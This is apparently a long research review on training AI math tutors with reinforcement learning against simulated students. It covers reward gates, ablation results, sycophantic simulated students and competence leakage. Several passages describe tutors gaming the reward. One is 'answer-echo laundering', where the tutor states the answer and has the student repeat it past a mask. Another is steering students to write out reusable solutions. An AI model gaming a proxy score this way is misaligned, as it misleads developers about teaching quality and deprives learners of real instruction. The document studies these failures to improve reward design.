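2. **Handover.** The dialogue fails if the tutor gives the final answer before the student has written it, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole path so that only arithmetic remains. A question is no excuse. "What do you get when you factor out *x*?" counts as naming the step.

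A dialogue that fails either gate gets a reward of −0.2. Otherwise, the reward is Δ, reduced if the gain is positive and the tutor's messages or reasoning were too long. The reduction weights each turn by its length, so a tutor can't avoid it by adding short filler messages around a lecture.

In TutorRL, a large enough rise in the solve rate could outweigh the penalty for telling the student the answer. Here, a dialogue that fails a gate gets a reward of −0.2 however well the student does afterwards. Macina and colleagues could therefore use one setting for all four sizes.

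The largest tutor's simulated gain rose from 0.22 before training to 0.29 after it. This tutor handed over the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training, while the 14B model's rate fell from 98% to 32%.

### Why the tutors kept telling

Macina and colleagues trained the 4B model three more times, leaving out one part of the design each time, to find out what each part does. They evaluated all the resulting tutors with the same masked post-test on new problems. The last column of the table uses MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues between human teachers and a language model playing the student. Midway through a dialogue, a scoring model compares the tutor's next message with the one the human teacher wrote.

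| Training of the 4B tutor | Simulated gain (95% interval) | Handover | Wins over human teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full recipe | 0.25 (0.21–0.29) | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 (0.20–0.27) | 61% | 65% |
| Without near-transfer problems | 0.23 (0.19–0.27) | 47% | 56% |
| Without the mask | 0.24 (0.20–0.27) | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The simulated gain hardly changes between the rows, while the handover rate doubles when the gates are removed. Macina and colleagues conclude that the student gains at most about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. They call telling "reward-neutral", meaning that it neither raises nor lowers the tutor's score.

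Reinforcement learning doesn't remove telling just because it stops earning extra reward. In the words of the paper, "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Macina and colleagues run sixteen dialogues on each problem and compare their rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor tells in eight of them and hints in the other eight, and the student gains 0.24 every time. All sixteen rewards equal their mean, so every advantage is zero and the update doesn't change the tutor. With the gates, the telling dialogues get −0.2 instead. The mean drops to 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.22, which gives the hinting dialogues an advantage of +1 and the telling ones −1, so the tutor learns to stop telling.

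Some models start training with a strong tendency to tell students the solution. The mask and the new problem remove the reward for doing this but don't penalize it. A tutor that tells the solution still gets a decent score, because the student usually writes something about what it was just told. The mask doesn't remove the student's own text, so the student can use it as a pattern for solving the new problem.

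Comparisons between finished tutors lead to the same conclusion. TutorRL and its untrained base model produce gains of 0.13 and 0.14, although both hand over the solution in more than 80% of dialogues. Untrained Qwen3-14B hands it over in 98% of dialogues and gets a gain of 0.19. Gemini 3.1 Pro does so in 5% and gets 0.21, and its interval overlaps with that of Qwen3-14B. Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about quality on outside benchmarks.

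The 61% is probably not an example of exploitation in the strict sense, which requires that training made the behaviour more common because it raised the simulated gain. If handing over the solution has no effect on that gain, training can't have made it more common for that reason. The starting rate would help to settle this, but the untrained 4B model's 17% is not a usable baseline, because most of its messages were empty and so couldn't contain a solution. The experiment does show that, among trained tutors, a score built to reward teaching did not distinguish a tutor that usually hands over the solution from one that usually doesn't.

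In the paper's account, the gates decide whether the tutor gives away the solution, and the new problem shapes how it teaches. The row without near-transfer problems fits this account less well. That tutor trained with both gates and still gave away the solution in 47% of dialogues, 16 points more than with the full recipe. A likely reason is that its student was tested on the tutored problem. Any solution that got into the student's own messages then raised the reward a lot, so the reward worked against the gates again, as it had in TutorRL. If so, the gates work best when giving away the solution already doesn't help the student on the test.

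These results come from one training run for each row, at one model size, with one saved version of each tutor. The intervals measure variation between problems, not between training runs, and they are wide enough to hide a difference of a few hundredths in the gain. The row without the mask is the weakest evidence because 27% of the tutor's turns in that run were empty and 40% of the dialogues broke off early. The tutor's low handover rate may simply reflect how little it said, so it is unclear how much the mask contributes. Macina and colleagues claim only that the comparison identifies which behaviour each part affects, not that every part is necessary.

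The results of Macina and colleagues also appear to conflict with those in *Sherpa*. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty for messages that failed their filters, the tutor's average on four measures of teaching quality fell from 79.2% to 70.6%, and to 66.0% when they doubled the penalty. They conclude from this that the tutor should be rewarded for student improvement alone. But in their system a blocked message never reaches the student, so it earns nothing even without a penalty. Their penalty also applies when the tutor wrongly guesses a student's preferences, which is hard to avoid at the start of a conversation. In the environment of Macina and colleagues, the student reads every message, and only the gates discourage the tutor from giving away the solution. The two results are compatible if a penalty is useful only where nothing else discourages giving away the solution or removes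 the benefit of doing so.

### What the student's own messages carry past the mask

The mask hides the tutor's messages but leaves everything the student wrote, some of which the student would have written without any teaching. The student sees only the problem when it takes the pre-test, but it takes the post-test after writing its own attempts at a problem of the same kind. A correct attempt serves as a worked example, and even a wrong one may contain a usable set-up. The student is instructed to open the conversation with its initial thoughts, so nearly every dialogue contains such text.

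It is unclear how much of the gain this accounts for. The untrained 4B model, with its mostly blank messages, produced a gain of 0.10, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.13. If all of that came from the student's own practice, the tutor would account for 0.15 of the full recipe's 0.25 gain, but only 0.03 of TutorRL's 0.13. This is a rough guide at best, since some of the messages did have content and a student that gets blank replies may write different things from one that gets real ones. A comparison in which the student only practises would measure the effect of practice directly. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) ran into a related problem in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*. Their simulated students were supposed to coax the answer out of a tutor but often solved the task themselves, which inflated the students' success.

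The variants can also be closer to the originals than the design intends. In the published examples, the near-transfer partner of 85,085 is 34,034, whose prime factors are 2, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The two numbers share all but one of their five prime factors, so a student that has written out the first factorization only needs to replace the 5 with a 2, which lowers the sum from 53 to 50. Macina and colleagues correctly point out that memorizing the first answer is useless because the second is different, but the working carries over almost unchanged. They print only four pairs, and the problems in each of the other three share a method but no such numbers, so this may be a rare accident.

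A tutor could exploit the student's notes by getting the solution into them. Macina and colleagues saw this happen while developing their method. The tutor stated the answer and asked the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". The mask removes the tutor's statement but keeps the student's repetition. This was one reason they read conversations by hand and had an independent judge score how much of the work the student had done alone. The correctness gate also has a rule against it. They observed the behavior directly in trained tutors, but the evidence is anecdotal because they give no figures for how often it occurred, either in development or in the finished tutors.

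The rule covers tutors that supply a text and ask for it back. It works less well against a series of small, individually harmless questions that lead the student to write out the solution line by line. A transcript in the paper comes close to this. The 27B tutor is helping with a sequence that begins 2, 6 and triples each time. It asks for the second term, then for the rule, then what to do with 6 to get the third term, and the student answers that six times three is eighteen. Macina and colleagues present the exchange as reasoning driven by the student, and the untrained model does give away more on the same problem. Yet under the rubric they used to grade pedagogy, the judge is supposed to watch for questions so narrow that the answer is trivial.

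The 27B tutor's habits changed in a way that fits an incentive to fill the student's notes. Macina and colleagues classified its moves on 100 tutoring moments from a benchmark with a different simulated student. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. The gates account for the drops in explaining and supplying answers. No part of the reward explicitly covers guiding questions or requests to justify a step. Macina and colleagues suggest that the tutor learned to use them because they make the student write down reasoning that the student can reuse.

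The scores on the tutored problem support that explanation. With the tutor's messages masked, the 27B tutor's student gains 0.46 on that problem and 0.29 on the variant. Untrained Qwen3-14B nearly always tells rather than asks, and its student gains 0.20 and 0.19. The tutors also differ in ability, but this pattern is consistent with questions leaving more of the solution in the student's own messages than telling does. The difference between 0.46 and 0.29 roughly indicates how much of that text helps only with the original problem.

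A tutor that asks for justifications probably helps pupils as well, in which case condition 2 of the definition would fail. Macina and colleagues cite a long line of research in which people learn more from what they produce than from what they are told. But the frozen student model gains from having the text in its context, whoever thought of it, while a pupil gains from the effort of producing it. As long as the student model works out what it writes, the reward favours the same tutor that a good teacher would. If the tutor dictates the text, the model should gain just as much and the pupil less, though no experiment has compared the two.

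Assigning independent work, a useful practice in which the tutor lets the student try a problem alone, fell to 0.0% of the 27B tutor's moves. Macina and colleagues explain that this practice helps over several problems, while their training dialogues cover only one and the test follows immediately. A flaw in the simulated student is not needed to explain the loss, because the same short schedule could teach a tutor to stop assigning independent work even if the students were human.

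## Simulated students that accept any correction

A tutor can raise the test score by getting part of a solution into the student's context, but with some simulated students it may not need to supply any mathematics. Researchers often prompt a capable model to play a student who has given a wrong answer. When the tutor says the answer is wrong, the model tends to drop it, solve the problem again using its full ability, and give the correct answer, largely regardless of what else the tutor said about the error.

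A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will get 63 for 82 − 25. If the teacher says only "try again", the pupil may well repeat the same faulty method and get 63 again. An explanation of borrowing shows the pupil what to change. A model playing this pupil can already subtract, so it is likely to give the correct answer, 57, after either message.

Researchers have demonstrated this behaviour in simulated students. Nobody has yet shown a trained tutor exploiting it.

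### Relevant, irrelevant and empty feedback

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model received a maths problem, a wrong answer that the prompt presented as its own, and one message from a teacher. The prompt told the model to respond as a real student who believed the answer was correct. The teacher's message took one of three forms:

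- targeted feedback, which addresses the misconception that produced the wrong answer
- misaligned feedback, which addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics
- generic feedback, which is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote both the targeted and the misaligned messages. Each message had to be one to three sentences long and could not reveal the answer. Only the description of the misconception changed in the instructions, so the two kinds of message look alike and differ in whether they fit the error.

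Do and colleagues count a flip when the model moves from the wrong answer to the correct one. If *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the flip rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the selective flip score is

SFS = *F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G)

A student that always corrects itself after relevant feedback and never otherwise scores 1. A student for which relevance makes no difference scores 0.

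One set of problems, Malrule, pairs arithmetic problems with the wrong answers that known faulty procedures produce. The other comes from the learning platform Eedi and consists of real multiple-choice questions, with a label for the misconception behind each wrong option. These are the results on Malrule with the basic prompt:

| Simulated student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
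| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Five of the seven models correct themselves at least 92% of the time after a message with no content. The two Llama models correct themselves more often when the message has content, but what the content is matters much less. Llama-3.3-70B's correction rate is 16 percentage points higher after feedback on the wrong misconception than after "try again", and only 2 points higher still after feedback on the right one. The Eedi results are similar (0.95, 0.94 and 0.95 for Qwen3-4B).

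Do and colleagues also tried a reflective prompt, which asks the model to think about whether the feedback connects to how it approached the problem. This raised both Llama models to 0.14 on Malrule, the highest score with any prompt. Nearly all of the increase came from fewer flips after "try again", and the models still accepted misaligned feedback almost as often as before.

In one published example of a flip, the student is given the equation |*x* + 1| = −14 and assigned the answer 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value cannot be negative. The misaligned message doesn't mention this, and instead warns against splitting |*x* + 1| into separate terms, which is not the mistake that leads to 13. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, as the student, still replies as if it had been given a helpful hint. It says it had totally forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative, and concludes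 that there is no solution.

One flaw in the design is that the prompt contains the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so a model may not be simulating any particular misconception. "Misaligned" feedback is then misaligned only with a label that the model never saw. A multi-turn version of the test partly addresses this by having the model explain in one sentence why it chose its answer before it receives feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that matched the intended misconception, according to a GPT-4o-mini judge. They still abandoned the misconception after any correction, and their scores stayed about as low as before, so the missing description doesn't explain these models' low scores well.

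It may still be one for Qwen3-4B, whose explanations averaged below 50% on coherence and fit. In the longer conversation, this model also became less stable and more often switched to a new wrong answer or gave no clear answer.

### How far agreeableness explains it

Do and colleagues call this "sycophantic problem solving". Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to. A common explanation is that developers tune chat models on people's ratings of their replies, and people often rate agreement highly. The same tuning also favours helpful and correct answers. Both effects make it harder for a model to play a mistaken pupil, because it tends to drop the wrong answer to agree with the teacher and then supply the right one to be helpful.

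The evidence points more to the second habit. A judge model sorted the replies by whether they engaged with the feedback. Bare agreement ("Oh, you're right. The answer is 57") was rare, and most flips came with a worked correction. A merely agreeable student would also follow a wrong diagnosis, often to another wrong answer. These models instead say that the feedback helped and then solve the problem some other way.

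The pattern across models also fits this. *Check My Work?* (2025), which measured sycophancy in prompts imitating students who ask for help, notes that more capable models tend to be less sycophantic, but in the flip experiment the more capable models flip most. Do and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between a model's capability and its selective flip score, but part of that correlation arises because they measure capability by *F*_G, which the score subtracts. A model with flip rates of 0.94 after misaligned feedback and 0.93 after generic feedback cannot score above 0.065, even if it always flips after targeted feedback.

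In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) suspect that habits from reward training make simulated pupils more focused and compliant as a conversation goes on. They had five models play students with various levels of ADHD-related traits. Over nine turns of free conversation, the models' descriptions of themselves on a questionnaire stayed the same, but other models rating their behaviour detected fewer of the strong or moderate traits. Replacing the free conversation with fixed questions about particular school situations removed up to 97% of this drift, which suggests that the training alone did not cause it.

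None of these studies compares a model before and after the tuning that supposedly makes it agreeable, and Do and colleagues tested only models that had already been tuned. It is well established that the models solve the problem again, but the idea that training for agreeableness or helpfulness causes this remains a plausible guess. Adak and colleagues stay closer to the evidence, saying only that the underlying model's prior tendencies shape a role-played student more than any defined state of knowledge does.

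### What diagnosing an error earns the tutor

No one has trained a tutor against these particular students, but the flip rates allow a rough calculation of what such a tutor would learn. Suppose the tutor sends one message to a student with a wrong answer. Its reward is the chance that the student then gets the same problem right, minus a cost *c* for every word:

*R* = *F* − *c* · (number of words)

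The generic message has 9 words. The targeted message in the absolute-value example has 66. With Qwen3-4B as the student, diagnosing the misconception raises the flip rate from 0.92 to 0.94, so it pays only if

*c* < (0.94 − 0.92) / (66 − 9) ≈ 0.00035

If the length penalty is any higher, the best message is "that's wrong, try again". This threshold is very low, only 0.035 off the reward per hundred words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the difference is 0.73 − 0.59 = 0.14, and the threshold is about 0.0025 per word, seven times higher.

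If a wrong diagnosis is as long as a right one, a penalty of 0.001 per word, which is between the two thresholds, gives the following rewards.

| Tutor's message | Reward with Qwen3-4B | Reward with Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis, 66 words | 0.874 | 0.664 |
| Wrong diagnosis, 66 words | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| "Try again", 9 words | 0.911 | 0.581 |

So two developers who start with the same tutor, problems and reward could end up with opposite tutors because they picked different student models. The one who picked Qwen3-4B, perhaps because it is better at maths, would get the tutor that says nothing.

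The Llama student gives tutors a better incentive to diagnose correctly, but much of the reward doesn't depend on the diagnosis being right. A correct diagnosis raises the flip rate by 0.14 over "try again", and a wrong one raises it by 0.09. A tutor that identifies the misconception half the time and guesses wrong otherwise would get an average flip rate of 0.705. Always identifying it would add 0.025. If that takes an extra question to the student, even a modest penalty per turn makes guessing the better policy. For Qwen3-4B, the same improvement in diagnosis would add 0.005.

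Without a penalty for words, diagnosing scores higher with both students, but only by 0.02 with Qwen3-4B. TutorRL samples eight test solutions per dialogue, so at a true solve rate of 0.93, the estimated rate typically varies by about 0.09 in either direction by chance. With four dialogues of each kind per problem, the average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 40 problems with Qwen3-4B and three with the Llama student. A training run covers thousands of problems, so the tutor could still learn to diagnose. But a small bias elsewhere in the reward, such as a judge that rejects slightly more of the longer messages, would outweigh the 0.02 difference.

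The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The test repeats the tutored problem immediately after a single message.
- The student responds to the tutor's messages as it did to those of GPT-OSS-120B.
- One example is representative of how long a diagnosis has to be.
- The student's error is assigned, so the model could have avoided it.

The last assumption matters most. TutorRL's student is also Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody gives it a wrong answer to defend. It gets most of its problems wrong without any script, so it has much less hidden ability for "try again" to bring out than a student doing simple arithmetic. The calculation therefore applies mainly to students whose mistakes come from a prompt. For those students, testing on a new problem of the same type may not help, since a model that can solve the first problem without tutoring can probably solve the second.

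Penalizing length is a normal design choice, and Macina and colleagues do it to discourage lecturing. But if the simulated student solves the whole problem again at the slightest prompt, the same penalty would push the tutor to be so brief that it says nothing useful.

### Training the student to be more stubborn

After the diagnosis, Do and colleagues retrained two of the models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to correct themselves selectively. They first fine-tuned them on synthetic examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote three student replies for each problem and each kind of feedback. After targeted feedback, the student had to explain its error and give the correct answer. After misaligned or generic feedback, it had to defend its answer, repeat it or sound confused. GPT-4o-mini also checked the replies, and the researchers discarded any that broke these rules, leaving about 7,100 examples for Malrule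 and 6,000 for Eedi.

The next step was preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The worse replies were the fine-tuned model's own failures, in which it typically corrected a mistake and explained the correction well after feedback that should not have helped.

The other method, which also started from the fine-tuned model, was reinforcement learning with the same GRPO algorithm that TutorRL uses on tutors. After targeted feedback, a flip earns +1 and no flip earns −1. After misaligned or generic feedback, a flip earns −0.5 and no flip earns +0.5. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

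⅓(2*F*_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − *F*_M) + ⅓(½ − *F*_G) = ⅔ [*F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G)]

which is two thirds of the selective flip score. Maximizing the reward therefore maximizes the score.

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama-3.1-8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Preference optimization added little. Reinforcement learning helped more consistently, and in three of the four cases it made targeted feedback more effective without doing the same for misaligned feedback. With the Llama model on Eedi, both kinds of feedback became more effective. Do and colleagues suggest that Eedi's misconceptions are so finely divided that a weaker model confuses similar ones. Models trained on one dataset also improved on the other, so they had not just memorized problems.

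Retraining the student would give the tutor a much stronger incentive to diagnose errors. Qwen3-4B's score on Malrule rises from about 0.01 to about 0.57, and the retrained model rarely flips after generic feedback. Diagnosing would then earn at least 0.57 more reward than saying "try again", before any penalty for length. It would remain the better choice up to a penalty of about 0.01 per word, nearly thirty times the earlier threshold. Do and colleagues trained only students, so whether a tutor would learn to diagnose is untested.

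The main weakness of the repair is that its target behaviour comes from rules that the researchers wrote and GPT-4o-mini acted out, not from observations of pupils. Models also do most of the evaluating. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the feedback, classified the replies and was one of the seven simulated students. This matters less for the flip rates, which depend on whether the final answer is correct, than for finer distinctions such as the one between constructive pushback and passive repetition. The data covers only mathematics. The retrained model can presumably still do the arithmetic, so a tutor optimized against it might find some other phrase that makes it give the correct answer. The experiments don't test for this, since their feedback comes from a fixed generator that is not optimized for reward.

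*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) instead gives its simulated student, Qwen2.5-32B, a written list of skills, each of which is mastered, missing or replaced by a false belief (for example, that "twice as many" means two more). After every tutor message, one call to the model determines whether the message changes anything on the list, and a second call generates the student's reply from the updated list.

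In 40 test cases, relevant feedback changed the targeted skill every time, while "try again", irrelevant feedback, misaligned feedback and the bare answer never did. This mostly confirms that the model follows its update instructions, which tell it to leave the list alone after a retry request, irrelevant feedback or a revealed answer. The bare answer raised the student's immediate accuracy to 82.5%, but accuracy was 7.5% when the student tried the same problem again without the answer in view. So the list does separate using an answer from knowing a method, which an ordinary frozen student cannot do.

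The rules also affect what a tutor learns. Ambati and colleagues generated replies in six teaching styles, tested which reply most often led this student to a correct answer, and fine-tuned a tutor on the most successful replies. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, students solve 4.3% of problems before tutoring. After up to five turns with a tutor, they reach 8.4% if it always gives hints, 7.3% if it always asks them to explain their reasoning, and 66.4% if it always works through a similar example. The trained tutor gets them to 72.7% and opens with a worked example 80.5% of the time.

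These differences reflect the simulated student's design at least as much as the effects of teaching. Under the update rules, the student masters a missing skill only when the teacher supplies the method or helps derive it, and a request for the method changes nothing. Someone who lacks a method may get little from a hint, but people who half remember one, or who notice a contradiction while explaining themselves, can recover without being told. This student has almost no way to do that. Replacing the over-eager student with this one removes the reward for empty messages but strongly rewards demonstrating the method, and nobody has checked whether that preference is right for real pupils.

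### How often people correct themselves

An obvious objection to the selective flip score is that real students also correct themselves after a bare "wrong". Many errors are slips, which students can catch when told to look again. Do and colleagues rule out slips by assuming that every wrong answer comes from a misconception. A teacher or an AI tutor working with real students can't assume that from the answer "63" alone.

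There is little data on how people revise their answers after minimal feedback. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (2014) analyses online homework in which students could resubmit wrong answers. The number of problems solved on each successive attempt falls roughly exponentially, as it would if every attempt had about the same chance of success. So people do recover without an explanation, but not very efficiently. The more attempts a course allowed, the lower the chance of success on each one, and with unlimited attempts more students gave up. The study describes students in help rooms trying formula after formula, starting from scratch each time. A simulated student that succeeds on 92% of its first retries behaves very differently. However, the homework figures mix slips, guesses and misconceptions, so they can't provide a human value for *F*_G.

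Experiments on feedback often leave out a condition in which people must correct their errors without seeing the answer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) compares three kinds of feedback on people's wrong equations, but even the least informative kind shows the correct equation, which leaves participants nothing to correct on their own.

People also accept irrelevant advice, but it can worsen their results. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 students debugged machine-learning models with the help of chatbots. They relied on irrelevant or incorrect advice more often when the chatbot was more sycophantic, and this led them towards worse results. Simulated students still reach the right answer after accepting irrelevant advice, because they don't really use it. The study is small and its advice came from chatbots, so it can't be used to estimate how often pupils would accept such advice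 from a teacher. It does raise the possibility that a wrong diagnosis is worse for people than none, which would put *F*_M below *F*_G. None of the seven models has that order on Malrule with the basic prompt. Some do in the other tests, but the gap is at most 0.02. Training a tutor on these models would give it little evidence that misdiagnosing a pupil can do harm.

A score near 1 is therefore the wrong target, because it describes a pupil who always understands after one relevant remark and never notices a mistake alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real class corrects itself 60% of the time after targeted feedback, 15% after misaligned feedback and 25% after "try again". Its selective flip score is 0.40. A simulator trained up to 0.9 would be further from this class than untrained Qwen3-4B, which scores 0.01, though in the opposite direction. It would teach the tutor that asking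 a pupil to check the work is pointless, even though that nine-word request fixes a quarter of this class's errors.

Matching the human score is not enough either. A student with flip rates of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 scores 0.015, and so does a student with rates of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, who hardly ever learns anything. The tutor's reward depends on the gaps between the rates, so a simulator needs to match people on all three. A measure that checks only whether the student accepts good guidance, such as Yang and colleagues' guidance responsiveness, would not detect a student that accepts all guidance.

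The rates could come from records of real tutoring. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took about 1,900 online conversations between trained tutors and middle-school students on Eedi and had models predict each student reply. One simulated student was GPT-4.1 with TutorRL's student prompt, almost unchanged. Like the other prompted models, it gave correct replies too often. When the real student made an error, it made the same error about 2% of the time. Small Llama models fine-tuned on real replies matched the students' style and types of conversational move much better, but still reproduced only 5% to 8% of the errors.

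Scarlatos and colleagues did not sort the tutors' messages by whether they addressed the student's actual mistake. With the messages sorted this way, researchers could estimate all three flip rates for human students from their replies, and fine-tune a simulated student on those replies instead of GPT-4o-mini's. The estimates would need some correction because tutors choose what to say based on how a student is doing. Trained tutors may also seldom give irrelevant feedback, which would make *F*_M the hardest of the three rates to estimate.

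## Simulated students that already know the material

If a simulated student fixes its error when the tutor says only "try again", it could already solve the problem. Other prompts, such as a rephrased question or a hint, can also elicit knowledge the student already had, and the post-test counts the result as learning.

A persona prompt can tell a model to act like a third-grader who never learned to borrow in subtraction, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still borrow correctly. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a broadly capable model to behave like someone who knows only part of the material. The model has to make the novice's mistake on every similar problem even though the correct method is available to it. They argue that a model cannot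 "unknow" a method, so expert knowledge keeps shaping its imitation of a novice.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty, but it also reports that models trained only to predict text reproduce many typical human errors. These models, which haven't had the later training that makes them assistants, usually make the errors less often than people do.

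### Denying knowledge while using it

An experiment on simulated survey respondents shows that a persona's own account of what it knows is unreliable. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real products and organisations with invented twins, such as psyllium husk and "psyllyer humb". Five models from OpenAI and Google rated both while playing people who knew little about the field. In the main condition, the researchers also told the models that the person had never heard of the item.

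Two of the models never answered yes when the researchers asked them, 96 times each, whether they knew the real items. But real items with a good reputation still scored 0.32 points higher than their nonsense twins on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.57 points lower than theirs. No people rated the items, and someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to a nonsense phrase. Lee and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate stored knowledge from guesses based on the wording. Still, a developer can't confirm that a simulated student doesn't understand borrowing just by asking it.

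Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what the simulated learner can access (concepts, strategies and resources), which gaps or misconceptions cause its errors, and how all this changes with instruction. They call this an epistemic state specification and grade it on five levels:

- **E0:** The developer specifies nothing.
- **E1:** The learner has a fixed set of skills or typical errors.
- **E2:** An outside signal, such as the position in a curriculum, changes what the learner can access.
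- **E3:** Explicit, stable misconceptions cause the errors.
- **E4:** The developer fits the learner's state and its changes to data from real learners.

The specification lets researchers test claims about a simulated student. If a misconception is supposed to cause its errors, the same errors should appear when someone rewords the problem or changes the numbers. Similarly, Ambati and colleagues test whether their simulated student's replies match the written list of skills it follows, and whether the tutor's feedback justifies each change to that list.

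But declaring a limit doesn't make the model stay within it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their scheme and that prompts are a fragile way to enforce it. The levels also don't measure hidden knowledge. TutorRL's Llama student would probably count as E0 because nobody specified what it knows, even though its errors are real. A much stronger model with a detailed misconception in its prompt would count as E3, even though the correct method is still in its weights.

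### How often the knowledge leaks out

Competence leakage occurs when a simulated student shows knowledge that, according to its profile, it lacks. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied it in conversations between human teachers and three simulated pupils. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, getting 351 for 325 − 74. A first-grader can add only by drawing and counting on from the first number. A fifth-grader insists on testing every property of an unknown powder before naming it. GPT-4o played the first-grader and GPT-5.3-chat the other two.

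The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 pupil utterances and 488 violations of the profiles, or about one for every seven utterances. The researchers selected transcripts with at least one violation, so this is not a base rate. They sorted the violations with the help of four judge models.

| Simulated pupil | Violations | Used knowledge beyond the profile | Noticed its error or learned when it should not |
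| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade 1, addition | 181 | 36.5% | 7.7% |
| Grade 3, subtraction | 251 | 66.9% | 12.4% |
| Grade 5, science | 56 | 55.4% | 10.7% |

In one example of the first kind, a teacher asks how many apples remain if someone takes 30 from 325. Raphael answers 295, although his method gives 315. In an example of the second kind, the teacher offers a hint and Raphael replies that his mistake was subtracting the smaller digit from the larger one each time. The study describes excess competence as the main failure in all three scenarios. That is clearly true for the subtraction and science scenarios, but in the addition scenario the two kinds together make up at most 44% of violations.

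The second kind would not always be a fault in a student used to train tutors. Raphael's profile includes an instruction not to learn borrowing even if the teacher explains it, because the exercise is meant to help teachers practise drawing out a pupil's thinking.

It is unclear what sets off a leak. The study calls the teacher's preceding remark the trigger, but does not sort triggers into types or control which questions the teachers asked. The two examples suggest that a story problem or an invitation to reconsider can be enough to cause a leak, but they don't show how often this happens.

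The researchers then replayed leaks from the subtraction and science scenarios with five model configurations, three times each. They presented the teacher's remark in four ways: alone, with the earlier conversation quoted in the system prompt, after a turn-by-turn replay of that conversation, or after a new conversation in which the tested model wrote the pupil's earlier turns itself. GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again at these rates:

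| Scenario | Remark alone | Conversation quoted | Conversation replayed | Conversation regenerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtraction | 61.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Science | 21.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

Earlier conversation appears to make the model less likely to stay in role, but the choice of cases exaggerates this effect. GPT-5.3-chat had already leaked in these conversations, so repeating them was likely to produce another leak. It leaks less often when it writes the earlier turns afresh, but still more often than when it is given the remark alone.

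More capable models generally leaked less. The selection of cases affects this comparison too, since the researchers chose cases where GPT-5.3-chat had failed, without selecting for the other models' failures. More reasoning did not reliably reduce leaking. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on isolated remarks but more in conversations.

### Ten-year-olds with near-perfect scores

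On a reading test, more capable models simulated pupils less accurately. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They split the school classes in half and used one half as the target for the simulation. Pupils in that half answered 68.7% of questions correctly. The researchers told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who may not always be right, and gave each simulated pupil the same questions as a real one.

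| Test-takers | Mean score | Divergence from target pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other half of the pupils | 66.1% | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 |

The divergence compares the distributions of individual scores. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they overlap less. Random guessing comes closer to the pupils than any model on this measure because its scores vary more. Its mean is slightly further off, though, at 31 points too low, while the models' means are 27 to 30 points too high.

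These scores don't prove that the models couldn't play a weaker reader. If 70% of pupils answer a question correctly, the typical answer is the right one, so a model that always gives the typical answer will score close to 100%. Balog and Bakken partly address this by telling two models to act as a below-average pupil. One largely ignored the instruction. The other complied, but its scores were still less like the pupils' than the scores from Balog and Bakken's proposed remedy.

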